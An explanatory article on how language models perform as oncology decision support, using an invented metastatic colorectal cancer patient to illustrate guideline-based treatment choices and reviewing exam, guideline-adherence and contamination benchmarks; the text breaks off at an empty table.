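# Language models as decision support in cancer care: benchmark scores and safe clinical use

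## How are cancer treatment decisions made, and what would a language model add?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces answers word by word. LLMs score highly on medical examinations, and hospitals, professional societies and companies are bringing them into cancer care as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Much of the evidence about these models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with reference answers. How well a benchmark score predicts safe advice depends on which decisions the advice has to get right. In oncology, these are linked decisions that several people make over months or years.

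Metastatic colorectal cancer, a cancer of the colon or rectum that has spread to other organs, is a good example of this series of decisions because almost every one depends on a test result. Helen, an invented patient, is a 66-year-old piano teacher who went to her doctor with tiredness and weight loss.

### From diagnosis to second-line treatment

A gastroenterologist examines Helen's bowel with a colonoscope, finds a tumour in the sigmoid colon, on the left side, and takes a biopsy. A pathologist confirms cancer. A CT scan of the chest, abdomen and pelvis then shows deposits throughout the liver and in lymph nodes beside the aorta, well away from the bowel. Doctors use these findings to stage the cancer by the depth of the tumour (T), the nearby lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M). Helen's cancer is M1b because it has spread to more than one distant site. About one patient in five already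 has metastases at diagnosis, according to the Spanish oncology societies' guideline, *2025 Updated version v1.0 SEOM-GEMCAD-TTD clinical guidelines for the systemic treatment* (Fernández Montes, Alonso and colleagues, 2025). The aim of treatment also depends on whether surgeons could remove every deposit, which might make a cure possible, so a liver surgeon has to look at the scans. Helen's disease is too widespread for surgeons to remove it all.

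Meanwhile a laboratory tests the biopsy for biomarkers, measurable features of a tumour or patient that help to decide treatment. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) wants the results ideally within two weeks, according to OncoDaily's *ESMO 2026 Guideline*, a summary of the society's April 2026 recommendations. The oncologist reads them in a set order, which *The Role of Monoclonal Antibody Targeted Therapy (Panitumumab)* lays out:

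1. Mismatch repair is the cell's machinery for correcting copying errors in DNA. If the tumour lacks it (dMMR, or MSI-high), immunotherapy usually comes first.
2. If repair is intact, the next result is BRAF. A mutation called V600E opens the way to encorafenib, a drug aimed at the mutated protein.
3. If BRAF is normal, RAS decides whether the antibodies cetuximab and panitumumab are worth giving. They block EGFR, a receptor that passes growth signals into the cell. The RAS protein sits further down the same signalling chain, as *Digestive cancers* explains, so blocking the receptor achieves nothing when RAS itself has an activating mutation.

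Helen's tumour has intact mismatch repair and no mutation in RAS or BRAF ("wild-type"). Its position also matters because tumours on the right side of the colon respond poorly to the EGFR antibodies.

Helen's oncologist next assesses what she can tolerate by grading her general fitness on the ECOG scale, where 0 means fully active, and checking her blood counts, kidneys, liver and other illnesses. *Japanese Society for Cancer of the Colon and Rectum (JSCCR) guidelines 2024* label patients only as "Fit" or "Vulnerable". ESMO is more exact about FOLFOXIRI, an intensive three-drug chemotherapy. Its wording, as reproduced in Guideline Central's (2026) comparison of three guidelines, is that FOLFOXIRI suits patients under 70 with an ECOG grade of 0 to 2, or those aged 71 to 75 with a grade of 0. This rule doesn't cover patients aged exactly 70, so a doctor has to use judgement.

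Experts disagree about whether patients should routinely have a blood test for variants of the gene DPYD before starting fluorouracil, the main drug in most colorectal chemotherapy. Some variants leave people short of the enzyme that breaks the drug down, so a standard dose can poison them. Fernández Montes and colleagues strongly recommend testing before the first dose. Six weeks after their guideline appeared, the Polish edition of the American guideline, NCCN's *Colon Cancer* (2025), advised against routine testing. NCCN, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, is an alliance of cancer centres and has since revised its guideline. Helen's oncologist orders the test, and the result is normal.

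The oncologist can only now choose the first-line regimen, the treatment given first. The usual base is FOLFOX or FOLFIRI. Both contain fluorouracil and leucovorin, which strengthens the fluorouracil; FOLFOX adds oxaliplatin, and FOLFIRI adds irinotecan. They work about equally well, but oxaliplatin gradually damages the nerves of the hands and feet, while irinotecan more often causes diarrhoea. Either base can be combined with an EGFR antibody or with bevacizumab, which hinders the growth of blood vessels into the tumour. *Colon Cancer, Version 3.2024, NCCN Clinical Practice Guidelines in Oncology* (Benson, Venook and colleagues, 2024) bases the choice on the goals of therapy, earlier treatment, the tumour's mutations and the drugs' differing toxicities. For a left-sided tumour like Helen's, ESMO recommends either base with an EGFR antibody. Nothing in her pathology report determines which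 base to use. Helen doesn't want numb fingers, so she and her oncologist choose FOLFIRI with the EGFR antibody cetuximab.

Calculating the dose requires current measurements. Helen is 165 cm tall and weighs 63 kg, so a common formula puts her body surface area at √(165 × 63 / 3600), or 1.70 square metres. At NCCN's 180 mg of irinotecan per square metre, she gets 306 mg. She also gets fluorouracil as a 680 mg injection, then 4,080 mg through a pump over about two days. The cycle repeats every two weeks. If she had had a partial enzyme deficiency, the oncologist might have reduced the fluorouracil, as Digestive Cancers Europe (2025) notes in a plain-language guide. The oncologist prescribes the drugs and a pharmacist checks the prescription. FOLFOXIRI and FOLFIRINOX are easy to confuse because they contain the same drugs, but NCCN lists the fluorouracil infusion at 3,200 mg per square metre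 for the first and 2,400 mg for the second.

Nurses and doctors ask Helen about side effects and check her blood before each treatment cycle. Every 8 to 12 weeks she has a scan and a blood test for CEA, a protein that many bowel tumours release. The oncologist may lower a dose, drop one drug or pause treatment.

After eleven months the scan shows new deposits. A radiologist measures them, and the oncologist judges that the treatment has stopped working. Helen's second-line options depend on which drugs she has already had and why she stopped them, because a drug that a patient gave up for its side effects may still work. After an irinotecan-based regimen, ESMO recommends an oxaliplatin-based one with bevacizumab. Helen avoided oxaliplatin the first time to protect her hands, but she now has fewer alternatives. She and her oncologist discuss it again, and this time she may decide differently.

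### What a treatment guideline looks like

A treatment guideline is a published, regularly revised set of recommendations by disease, stage and patient features. NCCN draws its guidelines as flowcharts. Helen's route through the Polish edition starts at the work-up for suspected metastatic disease. It then branches on mismatch repair status, on where the metastases are and whether surgeons can remove them, and on whether she can take intensive therapy. The route ends at seven regimens joined by "or". Three of them contain an EGFR antibody and are restricted, in brackets, to left-sided tumours with wild-type RAS and BRAF, so a patient with a RAS mutation has four options. Other conditions are in footnotes, including a warning to use irinotecan cautiously when bilirubin, a marker of liver function, is high.

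NCCN's *Development and Update of Guidelines* explains that panels deliberately list several options, because in many cases nobody has compared them directly and because the panels want to leave clinicians room to fit the treatment to the patient. A panel may mark an option "preferred", but the order of the list has no meaning. Most recommendations are category 2A, which means that they rest on lower-level evidence and that at least 85% of the panel voted for them. Panels may also leave out situations that they expect in 5% of cases or fewer, so the guidelines may not cover an unusual patient.

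Kann, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Length and Complexity of Clinical Practice Guidelines in Oncology, 1996-2019*, found that the average length of NCCN's guidelines for four common cancers rose from 26 to 198 pages, and the average number of distinct decision paths rose from 30 to 111. NCCN now maintains 91 guidelines and makes updates every week, according to its press release *Want to Stay Current on Latest in Cancer Prevention and Treatment* (2026).

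If Helen's tumour had carried the BRAF mutation, the date of the guideline would have mattered a great deal. The Polish edition of April 2025 reserves encorafenib for patients whose first treatment has failed. A large trial called BREAKWATER then reported median survival of 30.3 months for previously untreated patients given encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy, against 15.1 months on standard treatment. By April 2026 both NCCN and ESMO had moved encorafenib into first-line treatment, as Guideline Central's comparison shows. The American Society of Clinical Oncology's guideline, from October 2022, still recommends it only for later use. All these guidelines come from respected bodies, but anyone who relies on an older one will give a patient out-of-date advice.

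Even current guidelines disagree. For a right-sided tumour without mutations, ESMO allows doctors to consider an EGFR antibody, while NCCN restricts these drugs to left-sided tumours. Guidelines also differ because of funding and local supply. For example, the Polish edition prints in grey the treatments that Polish experts think appropriate but the health system does not pay for.

### What a tumour board does

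A tumour board is a meeting where specialists from several disciplines agree on a treatment recommendation. For Helen, these would be a medical oncologist, a bowel surgeon, a liver surgeon, a radiologist, a pathologist and a radiation oncologist. One of them presents the case in a few minutes, the radiologist shows the scans, and the group answers a specific question. In colorectal cancer, the question is very often whether the metastases can be removed now, might become removable after chemotherapy, or will never be removable. ESMO recommends this discussion at diagnosis for every patient with metastatic disease.

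Boards also compensate for outdated guidelines. Germany's lung cancer guideline was not updated between February 2018 and December 2022, during what *Guideline adherence of tumor board recommendations in lung cancer* calls a revolution in treatment, and specialists had to bring the newer evidence to the board themselves. The treating doctor must still propose the board's recommendation to the patient, who may refuse it.

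### The jobs proposed for a model

May (2026) notes in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* that proposed uses of LLMs in oncology range from patient education and paperwork to complex decision support. Four uses for clinicians come up repeatedly, and they differ in how much harm a mistake can do before someone notices it.

Summarising a record carries the least risk, because a doctor can check the model's one-page summary of Helen's letters, scans and laboratory results against the originals. Answering a reference question, such as the standard dose of irinotecan in FOLFIRI, is somewhat riskier because a busy doctor may act on the answer directly, though a pharmacist can still look it up. To prepare a tumour board case, the model picks out the stage, biomarkers and earlier treatments and frames the question for the meeting. If it leaves out the DPYD result, six specialists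 may deliberate without it. Proposing a treatment is the riskiest task, because it depends on every earlier step and a wrong proposal can look as reasonable as a right one.

The ranking is only rough, because risk also depends on how a product is used. For example, a summary that omits an earlier course of oxaliplatin poses little risk until someone uses it to choose a regimen.

The systems come in three forms. A model used alone answers from its training and whatever the user types in, so its answers may not reflect guideline changes made after its training text was collected. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches passages from chosen documents, such as the current guideline, and the model then answers from them. In an agent, the model plans several steps and calls tools such as a search engine, a dose calculator, or a program that reads scans.

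### The kinds of test

Researchers have tested these systems in five main ways, which sit at very different distances from Helen's clinic.

In a multiple-choice exam, the model must pick the correct answer from a short list, such as which antibody to add for a left-sided tumour with wild-type RAS. Marking is quick and objective, but the question writer has already decided which facts matter and included the right answer among the options.

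A vignette is a short patient case written for a test. The model has to produce its own recommendation, which is graded by specialists or against a marking scheme. However, a person has already summarized the patient's case in a paragraph.

Concordance is the share of cases in which a model's recommendation matches a reference. When the reference is a guideline, the score depends on which guideline and version is used, and on whether any permitted option counts as a match. For example, an EGFR antibody for a right-sided tumour could match ESMO's guideline but not NCCN's. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) treats the guideline as a graph whose nodes are decisions and whose end points are treatments, so it can score how much of the path through the graph the model got right separately from whether it reached the right treatment.

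The reference can also be a decision made by doctors, either a tumour board's recommendation or the treatment the patient received. Unell and colleagues warn against assuming that the treatment received is the correct answer, because it also reflects patients' preferences, drug availability, hospital protocols and the physician's experience. A model that recommended FOLFOX for Helen would be marked wrong, although ESMO recommends it equally. Some matches will also occur by chance, so better studies report agreement beyond chance.

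In a patient trial, clinicians treat real patients with or without the system, ideally assigned at random, and researchers compare the decisions, side effects or survival. These trials are slow and expensive, and the model tested may have been off the market for a year by the time researchers publish the results.

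## What do high exam scores show?

Multiple-choice exams are the easiest of these tests to run, so they have the longest record. In about three years, models' scores on oncology exams have risen from roughly the level of an average trainee to close to the maximum.

### Scores since 2023

*Comparative Evaluation of LLMs in Clinical Oncology* (Rydzewski et al., 2024) was one of the largest early tests. It put 2,044 questions to five models, three times each, on subjects ranging from surgery and radiotherapy to statistics and cancer biology. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered about 69% correctly. It was the only model to beat the median of the human comparison group, whose results came from exams in 2013 and 2014. The models did worse on clinical oncology, the subject closest to patient care, than on statistics, physics and biology.

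Longwell, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Large Language Models on Medical Oncology Examination Questions*, used a smaller set but examined the mistakes more closely. In 2023 they tested GPT-4 on 147 questions: 52 from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), 75 from ESMO's practice exams and 20 that three oncologists wrote for the study. GPT-4 got 125 right, or 85.0%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 60.5%. GPT-4 scored 88% on the ESMO questions. In ESMO's 2022 exam, the pass mark was 53.2% and the average candidate scored 60.7%. GPT-4 was less reliable on newer medicine, missing 11% of the questions that needed only evidence from before 2018 but a third of those that needed evidence from after 2019.

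Later models have closed much of the remaining gap. Dinç, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, tested GPT-5 on the 2021 American in-training exam for radiation oncologists, which earlier researchers had used to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Evaluating the capability of large language models in radiotherapy* covers the Japanese board exams. The usual benchmark for medicine as a whole is MedQA, a public set of medical exam questions. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested models on all 1,273 of its English test questions in October 2026. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports MedQA scores from a 2026 study in Nature Medicine. The table shows the best result from each source.

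| Exam | Best model | Published | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCO, ESMO and new questions | GPT-4 | June 2024 | 85.0% | Longwell and colleagues |
| US radiation oncology in-training exam | GPT-5 | December 2025 | 92.8% | Dinç and colleagues |
| Japanese radiation oncologist board exam | ChatGPT-5 Pro | January 2026 | 90.3% | *Evaluating the capability of large language models in radiotherapy* |
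| MedQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 97.4% | eMarketer |
| MedQA | GPT-6.1 Sol | October 2026 | 96.9% | Freyer and colleagues |

Language models can now answer nearly all the questions on text-based general medical exams. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 40 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, which leaves too little room to distinguish the best models. On oncology exams, only the best model scores nearly as high, and it has some gaps. GPT-5 scored 75% on gynaecological cancers and correctly answered only two of the seven questions that required it to interpret an image. On the Japanese exam, the standard ChatGPT-5 scored 75.4%, 15 points below the Pro version, so a hospital that buys the standard version because of the Pro result would not get the model that earned that score.

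A recent publication date can also mislead readers about how current the tested models are. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* (Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were all several generations old when the paper appeared in May.

### What an exam question supplies

One of the ASCO questions in Longwell and colleagues' study describes a 61-year-old woman whose right-sided colon cancer has spread to her liver and lungs. Four months of FOLFOX and bevacizumab have shrunk the tumours, but nerve damage now stops her gardening and preparing meals. Her tumour has intact mismatch repair, wild-type RAS and a BRAF V600E mutation. The four options are to continue the treatment or switch to bevacizumab with capecitabine (a tablet that the body turns into fluorouracil), encorafenib with cetuximab, or FOLFIRI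 with bevacizumab.

The writer of the exam question has already picked out the relevant facts. In a clinic, the BRAF result might be in a scanned letter from another hospital, and the nerve damage might come up only if a nurse asks what the patient has stopped doing at home. The record would also contain dozens of irrelevant facts, and nobody would have decided that the choice of drugs was the only question or narrowed the answers to four. Freyer and colleagues list similar limits for MedQA, where the supplied information is assumed to be enough to choose an answer, while a real record may leave the decision unresolved. Exam questions are also neutrally worded, whereas a clinician's question may contain a mistaken belief.

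An exam question also has a settled answer, but that answer can go out of date as guidelines change. GPT-4 chose encorafenib and cetuximab for this patient. The oncologists marked this wrong because the chemotherapy was working and she only needed to stop the oxaliplatin. NCCN and ESMO have since moved encorafenib into first-line treatment, so a patient like her might now receive it from the start. The oncologists said that another GPT-4 answer they had marked wrong, on a tumour high in the rectum, reflected changing evidence and regional differences in practice.

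Real cases often have no agreed answer. Dinç and colleagues also wrote 60 vignettes based on patients treated in 2025 and asked four senior radiation oncologists to rate GPT-5's treatment plans. The plans scored well for correctness, averaging 3.24 out of 4. But the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.083, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so it's hard to say how many of the plans were right.

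Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 models 29 standard cases, revealing the facts of each case in stages, as Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information, according to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, but the models were poor at listing the possible illnesses earlier on.

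*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request each piece of clinical information separately. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher. The cases also differed from MedQA questions in other ways, so the gap between 68.1% and the MedQA scores is only a rough guide to how much having to request information lowers scores.

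### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the medical content unchanged. A clinical expert then checked whether the new option was the only correct choice, which left 68 questions, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. A model that understood the case should reject the other options and pick the new one.

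All six models did worse on slightly altered medical questions, even though the researchers asked them to reason step by step. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* reports drops of around 9% to 16% for the more robust models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. GPT-4o dropped by over 25%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by over 33% and Llama 3.3-70B by nearly 40%.

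Scores may have fallen because the models partly match patterns, picking the option that usually goes with a case like this one. That would be dangerous in a clinic, where the usual treatment is sometimes wrong for the patient. But the altered questions are also harder, because choosing "none" means being sure that every other option is wrong, whereas a person can often recognise the right drug in a list. Testing doctors on both versions would show how much of the fall comes from this extra difficulty. The result is from 2025, and newer models have replaced all six. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were built for reasoning, had the smallest falls, so current models may well lose less.

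### The colorectal exam that six models failed

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues published far lower scores. They tested six models on 137 multiple-choice questions adapted from China's 2023 colorectal cancer guidelines. The best, Kimi K2 Thinking, got 27.7%, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbots Score Below 28% on Colorectal Cancer Questions* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 got 26.3%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 16.1%, DeepSeek V3.2 15.3%, GPT-5.1 14.6% and Qwen3-Max 13.9%. The researchers instructed the models to output only the letter of the correct option and not to explain their reasoning.

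Ignorance alone cannot explain these scores. Each question had four options, according to *The Cancer Exam That AI Failed*, an episode of the medical AI podcast Code & Cure, so random guessing would get about 34 of the 137 right. Qwen3-Max got 19, a score that random guessing would produce well under 1% of the time, and three other models also scored below chance. Either something must have drawn Qwen3-Max towards wrong answers or something must have gone wrong in the test.

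Chen and colleagues argue that the models were matching keywords. When a question specified a short course of radiotherapy, for example, models gave the dose for the long course, which appears more often in the literature. Some questions also depended on local facts, such as where colorectal cancer ranked among China's cancers in a 2020 report.

The ban on explanations may also have lowered the scores. Models often do better when they write out their reasoning before answering, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests a gain of 15% to 20% in medical accuracy. But that estimate comes from other tests, and even 20 extra percentage points would bring GPT-5.1 to only about 35%.

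The effect of reasoning also varies by model. *Benchmarking LLM Performance on Breast Oncology Multiple-Choice Questions* (Odabashian, 2025) tested models on 273 questions from ASCO's question bank. Step-by-step prompting raised Claude Opus from 79.5% to 86.4%, while GPT-4 fell from 81.3% to 80.95%. The written reasoning also showed where models had relied on outdated guidelines or misread trials, which a score would have hidden. Freyer and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in three newer models. Higher effort raised the scores of two models by about one percentage point and lowered the third's by about the same amount.

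Other models have scored very well while answering with only a letter. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in its MedQA test, at a low reasoning setting. *Benchmarking large language models on a Chinese radiation oncology technology examination-preparation question set* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also required letter-only answers, and two versions of DeepSeek V4 scored 98.4% and 99.8%. Such models may still reason before they produce the visible letter. Code & Cure's hosts doubt that Chen and colleagues' prompt could reliably have prevented such hidden reasoning.

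DeepSeek V3.2's results are the hardest to reconcile. It scored 15.3% in the colorectal study but 97.1% on 250 multiple-choice questions about testicular cancer in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Testicular Cancer Education*. Likewise, GPT-5, which is closely related to GPT-5.1, got around 90% of the gastrointestinal questions right in Dinç and colleagues' exam. The differences between Chinese and Western guidelines are too small to explain a gap of this size.

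The test itself also shows signs of a problem. The models missed easy questions as often as hard ones, which is strange for a model with any knowledge of the subject. A mismatch between the recorded answers and the answer key would produce this pattern, though nothing published so far establishes that it happened. The researchers also sorted the errors into failures to retrieve facts (65%), faulty logic (25%) and hallucinations, or invented statements (10%). It is hard to see how they could do this reliably from single-letter answers. Zhu and colleagues, who used a similar prompt, wrote that they could not classify errors reliably because they had no reasoning to examine.

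The study is therefore weak evidence of how much these models know about colorectal cancer. Researchers should rerun the 137 questions with a rechecked answer key, once with reasoning allowed and once with it forbidden. Clinicians have a simpler reason not to ask for only the letter of an answer: it gives them no reasoning to check.

### Contamination

High scores can also be misleading because exam questions are often online with their answers. If a question was in the training text, a model may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out, a problem called contamination. MedQA may well be affected because it has been public for years, and Freyer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much of it was in their models' training text.

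The most direct way to check for memorisation is to write new questions. GPT-4 got 17 of Longwell and colleagues' 20 new questions right, which matches its overall score of 85%. Rydzewski and colleagues found similar trends on 50 questions chosen to rule out overlap with the training data. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the early scores, although 20 questions are too few for a precise estimate (95% confidence interval 62% to 97%). The same conclusion can't be drawn for later models, which may have trained on questions that were new in 2023.

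Zhu and colleagues reported a suspicious result that is hard to interpret. Their 1,053 questions came from a 2025 exam-preparation book, and the DeepSeek models date from April 2026, so the training text could have included the book. When the researchers translated the questions into English, the two DeepSeek versions' scores fell from 98.4% to 66.5% and from 99.8% to 76.9%, while GPT-4o's score rose from 56.7% to 62.6%.

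The DeepSeek models may have produced these results because they had memorised the Chinese questions, or because they had learned about Chinese equipment and procedures only in Chinese. Flaws in the translation could also explain the results, although a senior physicist had reviewed it. Zhu and colleagues say they can't determine what part the training data played. Whatever the cause, a model that scored 99.8% in one language scored lower on the same questions in another.

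### Harmful errors and chains of decisions

Every wrong answer lowers an exam score equally, but some may do a patient no harm while others may be fatal. Longwell and colleagues had oncologists rate the harm that each of GPT-4's 22 wrong answers could do if a doctor acted on it. The oncologists judged that 18 of them, or 12% of the answers to all 147 questions, had a medium or high likelihood of causing moderate to severe harm.

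Four of the 18 could have caused severe or life-threatening harm. One question described a patient with bladder cancer whose kidneys had only partly recovered from an acute injury. The patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, was 38 millilitres per minute. GPT-4 recommended cisplatin-based chemotherapy, which is the standard approach but dangerous for someone with such poor kidney function. This error lowers the exam score by one mark, the same as a mistake about a drug's mechanism.

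The 12% applies to GPT-4 in 2023, and current models make fewer mistakes. If a model with 97% accuracy made the same mix of errors, about 2.5% of its answers would be potentially harmful. But the share of errors that are potentially harmful may have changed in newer models, and accuracy scores don't measure it.

Repeating a question can catch some errors. On a second attempt, GPT-4 corrected 12 of its 22 wrong answers. A model's stated confidence is only partly helpful for spotting errors. Freyer and colleagues tested 13 "decision models", which choose from a list and attach a probability to each option. Among answers the models gave a probability of at least 90%, the error rate ranged from 1.7% for the best model to 12.8% for the worst.

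Treatment decisions also depend on several answers in a row. For Helen, a model would have to interpret her mismatch repair, BRAF and RAS results, take account of the tumour's position, judge her fitness and calculate the dose. Suppose it gets each of these six steps right 95% of the time, and that the steps are independent, so that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more or less likely. The chance of getting all six right is:

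0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

About one patient in four would then have at least one error in the chain. To get the whole chain right 95% of the time, the model would need about 99.1% accuracy at each step.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads a pathology report may get both RAS and BRAF wrong for the same patient, and this clustering leaves more patients with no errors. The whole chain would be right 95% of the time if all the errors fell on the same patients, but only 70% of the time if no patient had more than one. The calculation also leaves out people who might catch a mistake, such as the pharmacist who checks the dose. The 74% figure therefore illustrates how errors accumulate and is not an estimate of a real system's accuracy.

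### What exams are good for

Safe advice requires knowledge, and exams measure knowledge. A model that fails to recognize that a RAS mutation rules out EGFR antibodies is a poor candidate for a cancer clinic, and exams can identify such a model with little effort. BioMistral, a small model, answered only 50 of Longwell and colleagues' 147 questions correctly, even though its extra training on biomedical papers might make it seem a sensible choice for a hospital. Doctors have to pass exams too, but they also spend years treating patients under supervision.

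Large differences in exam scores can also carry over to more realistic tests. In the Nature Medicine study, the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on MedQA than two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). They also scored higher on a test of open-ended medical conversations, with 77% to 88% compared with 61% to 63% for the clinicians' products.

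JMIR, a medical journal, reported that OpenEvidence has called for the study's retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in its methods. The researchers also relied on a panel of three AI models to grade answers. If the results hold up, the top models ranked differently on the two tests, with Gemini leading on MedQA but scoring almost nine points below GPT in the conversations.

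A hospital can therefore reject a model for a poor exam score, but it shouldn't choose between two models because one scored 97% and the other 95%. To choose between them, it needs tests closer to its own decisions, such as tests on guideline pathways. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that current models share a limit on these pathways.

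## Can models follow treatment guidelines?

Following a guideline takes more than knowing what it recommends. Somebody first had to work out which branch of the flowchart Helen belonged on. If she had had two small deposits in her liver instead of many, she might have belonged on a branch that starts with a surgeon, and even the best choice of drugs from the other branch would have been the wrong plan. Her oncologist then had to choose between two acceptable regimens, FOLFOX and FOLFIRI. Months later, when that first treatment stopped working, the oncologist had to recall which regimen ESMO recommends next.

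Recalling a recommendation, choosing within a pathway, and finding the right pathway are separate skills. Researchers have tested models on all three, and the models do best at recall and worst at finding the right pathway.

### Recalling a recommendation

Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*. In March 2023 they gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer and asked in four different wordings how to treat each one. Oncologists compared the answers with NCCN's 2021 guidelines because the model's training text ended in that year. All 102 answers that recommended a treatment included at least one that NCCN accepted, but 35 (34%) also included at least one that it didn't. Of all 104 answers, 13 contained a hallucinated treatment, often a local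 treatment for advanced disease.

This is a third of the answers, not a third of the recommended treatments as the paper's discussion describes it. Every one of those answers also contained something right, which makes the errors harder to catch than in a plainly wrong answer. Fewer answers included a treatment from outside the guideline when the question mentioned NCCN (5 of 26) than with each of the other three wordings (8 to 11).

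Later results are much better. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o in Addressing Complex Clinical Questions*, Meyer, Bresler and colleagues (2026) wrote 135 questions from 45 pages of NCCN's 2024 rectal cancer guideline and put them to GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Two physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 3 counted as correct. By this measure, 127 answers (94.1%) were correct. The other eight (5.9%) were partly or wholly wrong, and the errors were concentrated in treatment decisions that depend on several conditions in a row.

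The 94% figure is generous because the researchers allowed up to three clarifying questions per query. Only 102 answers (75.6%) were completely correct without extra prompting. The two physicians also never disagreed about a rating, which is unusual. In Chen, Kann and colleagues' study, all three oncologists gave the same score only 62% of the time. Eight errors are too few to establish the pattern, but larger tests have also found it.

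Guerrero-Ramos, Fernández Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for guideline-based clinical questions*, gave three models the guideline, so they tested reading rather than recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini each answered 75 questions about cancers of the bladder and upper urinary tract. Panels of 7 to 10 specialists rated the answers in two rounds (a Delphi study) and reached a consensus in favour of all 75 of Gemini's answers, 72 of GPT's and 59 of Claude's. Most of Claude's shortfall was on upper urinary tract cancers, where only 14 of its 25 answers reached that consensus.

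A model given the right guideline can still give answers that specialists won't endorse, although two of these three rarely did. The researchers had already converted the guideline's figures and tables into plain text. This helped the models with the hardest part of the document, because much of a guideline's branching logic is in its figures.

### Choosing within a pathway

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 55 NCCN decision trees. Each question describes a patient who fits one path through a tree, and the answer options are the end points of that tree. The model therefore only has to choose the right end point, without first working out which tree applies to the patient.

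GPT-4.1 did best of the 25 models. Models that ranked higher on a test of medical knowledge also tended to rank higher here, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. Scores also correlated with the models' ability to follow instructions, at 0.71. Putting the tree into the prompt helped most models, and it doubled the weighted accuracy of Meditron-70B, an older medical model, from 23% to 46%.

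*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models across medicine, using 7,458 invented cases drawn from 440 guidelines. Each model received the full guideline along with the case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75.4% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.1% and GPT-5.4 in 63.1%.

The researchers also compared each model's listed steps with the guideline's. Of the 16 models, GPT-5.4 followed the guideline's steps most closely, but Claude got more of the final decisions right. Claude sometimes reached the correct decision after skipping steps or taking them in the wrong order. A doctor who checks only the final recommendation would miss this, and skipping a step might lead to the wrong decision for another patient.

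Scores fell sharply when the models had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time. Claude's accuracy dropped to 45.4% and GPT-5.4's to 23.7%, although part of GPT-5.4's drop came from conversations it failed to complete in the required format.

In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared how often models recognise a guideline recommendation with how often they follow it. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from guidelines in every specialty and had a language model write a conversation around each one. Eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, identified the recommendation in the finished conversation 71% to 90% of the time. The researchers then cut each conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation and had the models write the next reply.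 Only 22% to 63% of the replies followed the recommendation.

DeepSeek-R1 was the best model at recognising recommendations but not at applying them. It recognised 89.6% and applied 50.0%, while GPT-5 recognised 79.5% and applied 63.2%.

Some of this gap comes from the design. Spotting a recommendation on the page is easier than recalling it, and a sensible reply to a patient may deal with something else first. But the gap appeared in all eight models and in every specialty, so the design probably doesn't account for all of it. The language model that marked the replies also made mistakes in the models' favour, such as counting a passing mention of immunotherapy as a match for tebentafusp, a specific drug for a rare melanoma of the eye.

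### The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark

These tests don't isolate the moment when a patient has to move from one pathway to another. In August 2026, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* introduced the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, which has items written to isolate that moment.

The benchmark has 2,005 items. Of these, 1,586 come from 69 NCCN guidelines as they stood in March 2026. Each describes a patient at some point in a flowchart, and the model has to give the next step. The other 419 come from published case reports of advanced colorectal cancer. For those, the model has to recommend a regimen, and the reference answer is the regimen the patient's doctors gave. In May 2026, the researchers tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on all the items, using the same prompts for each model.

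The table shows five of the six types of NCCN item, with examples from the paper. The sixth type, where the guideline allows only one path, has just three items.

| Type of item | Example | Items | Best model's score | Items no model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
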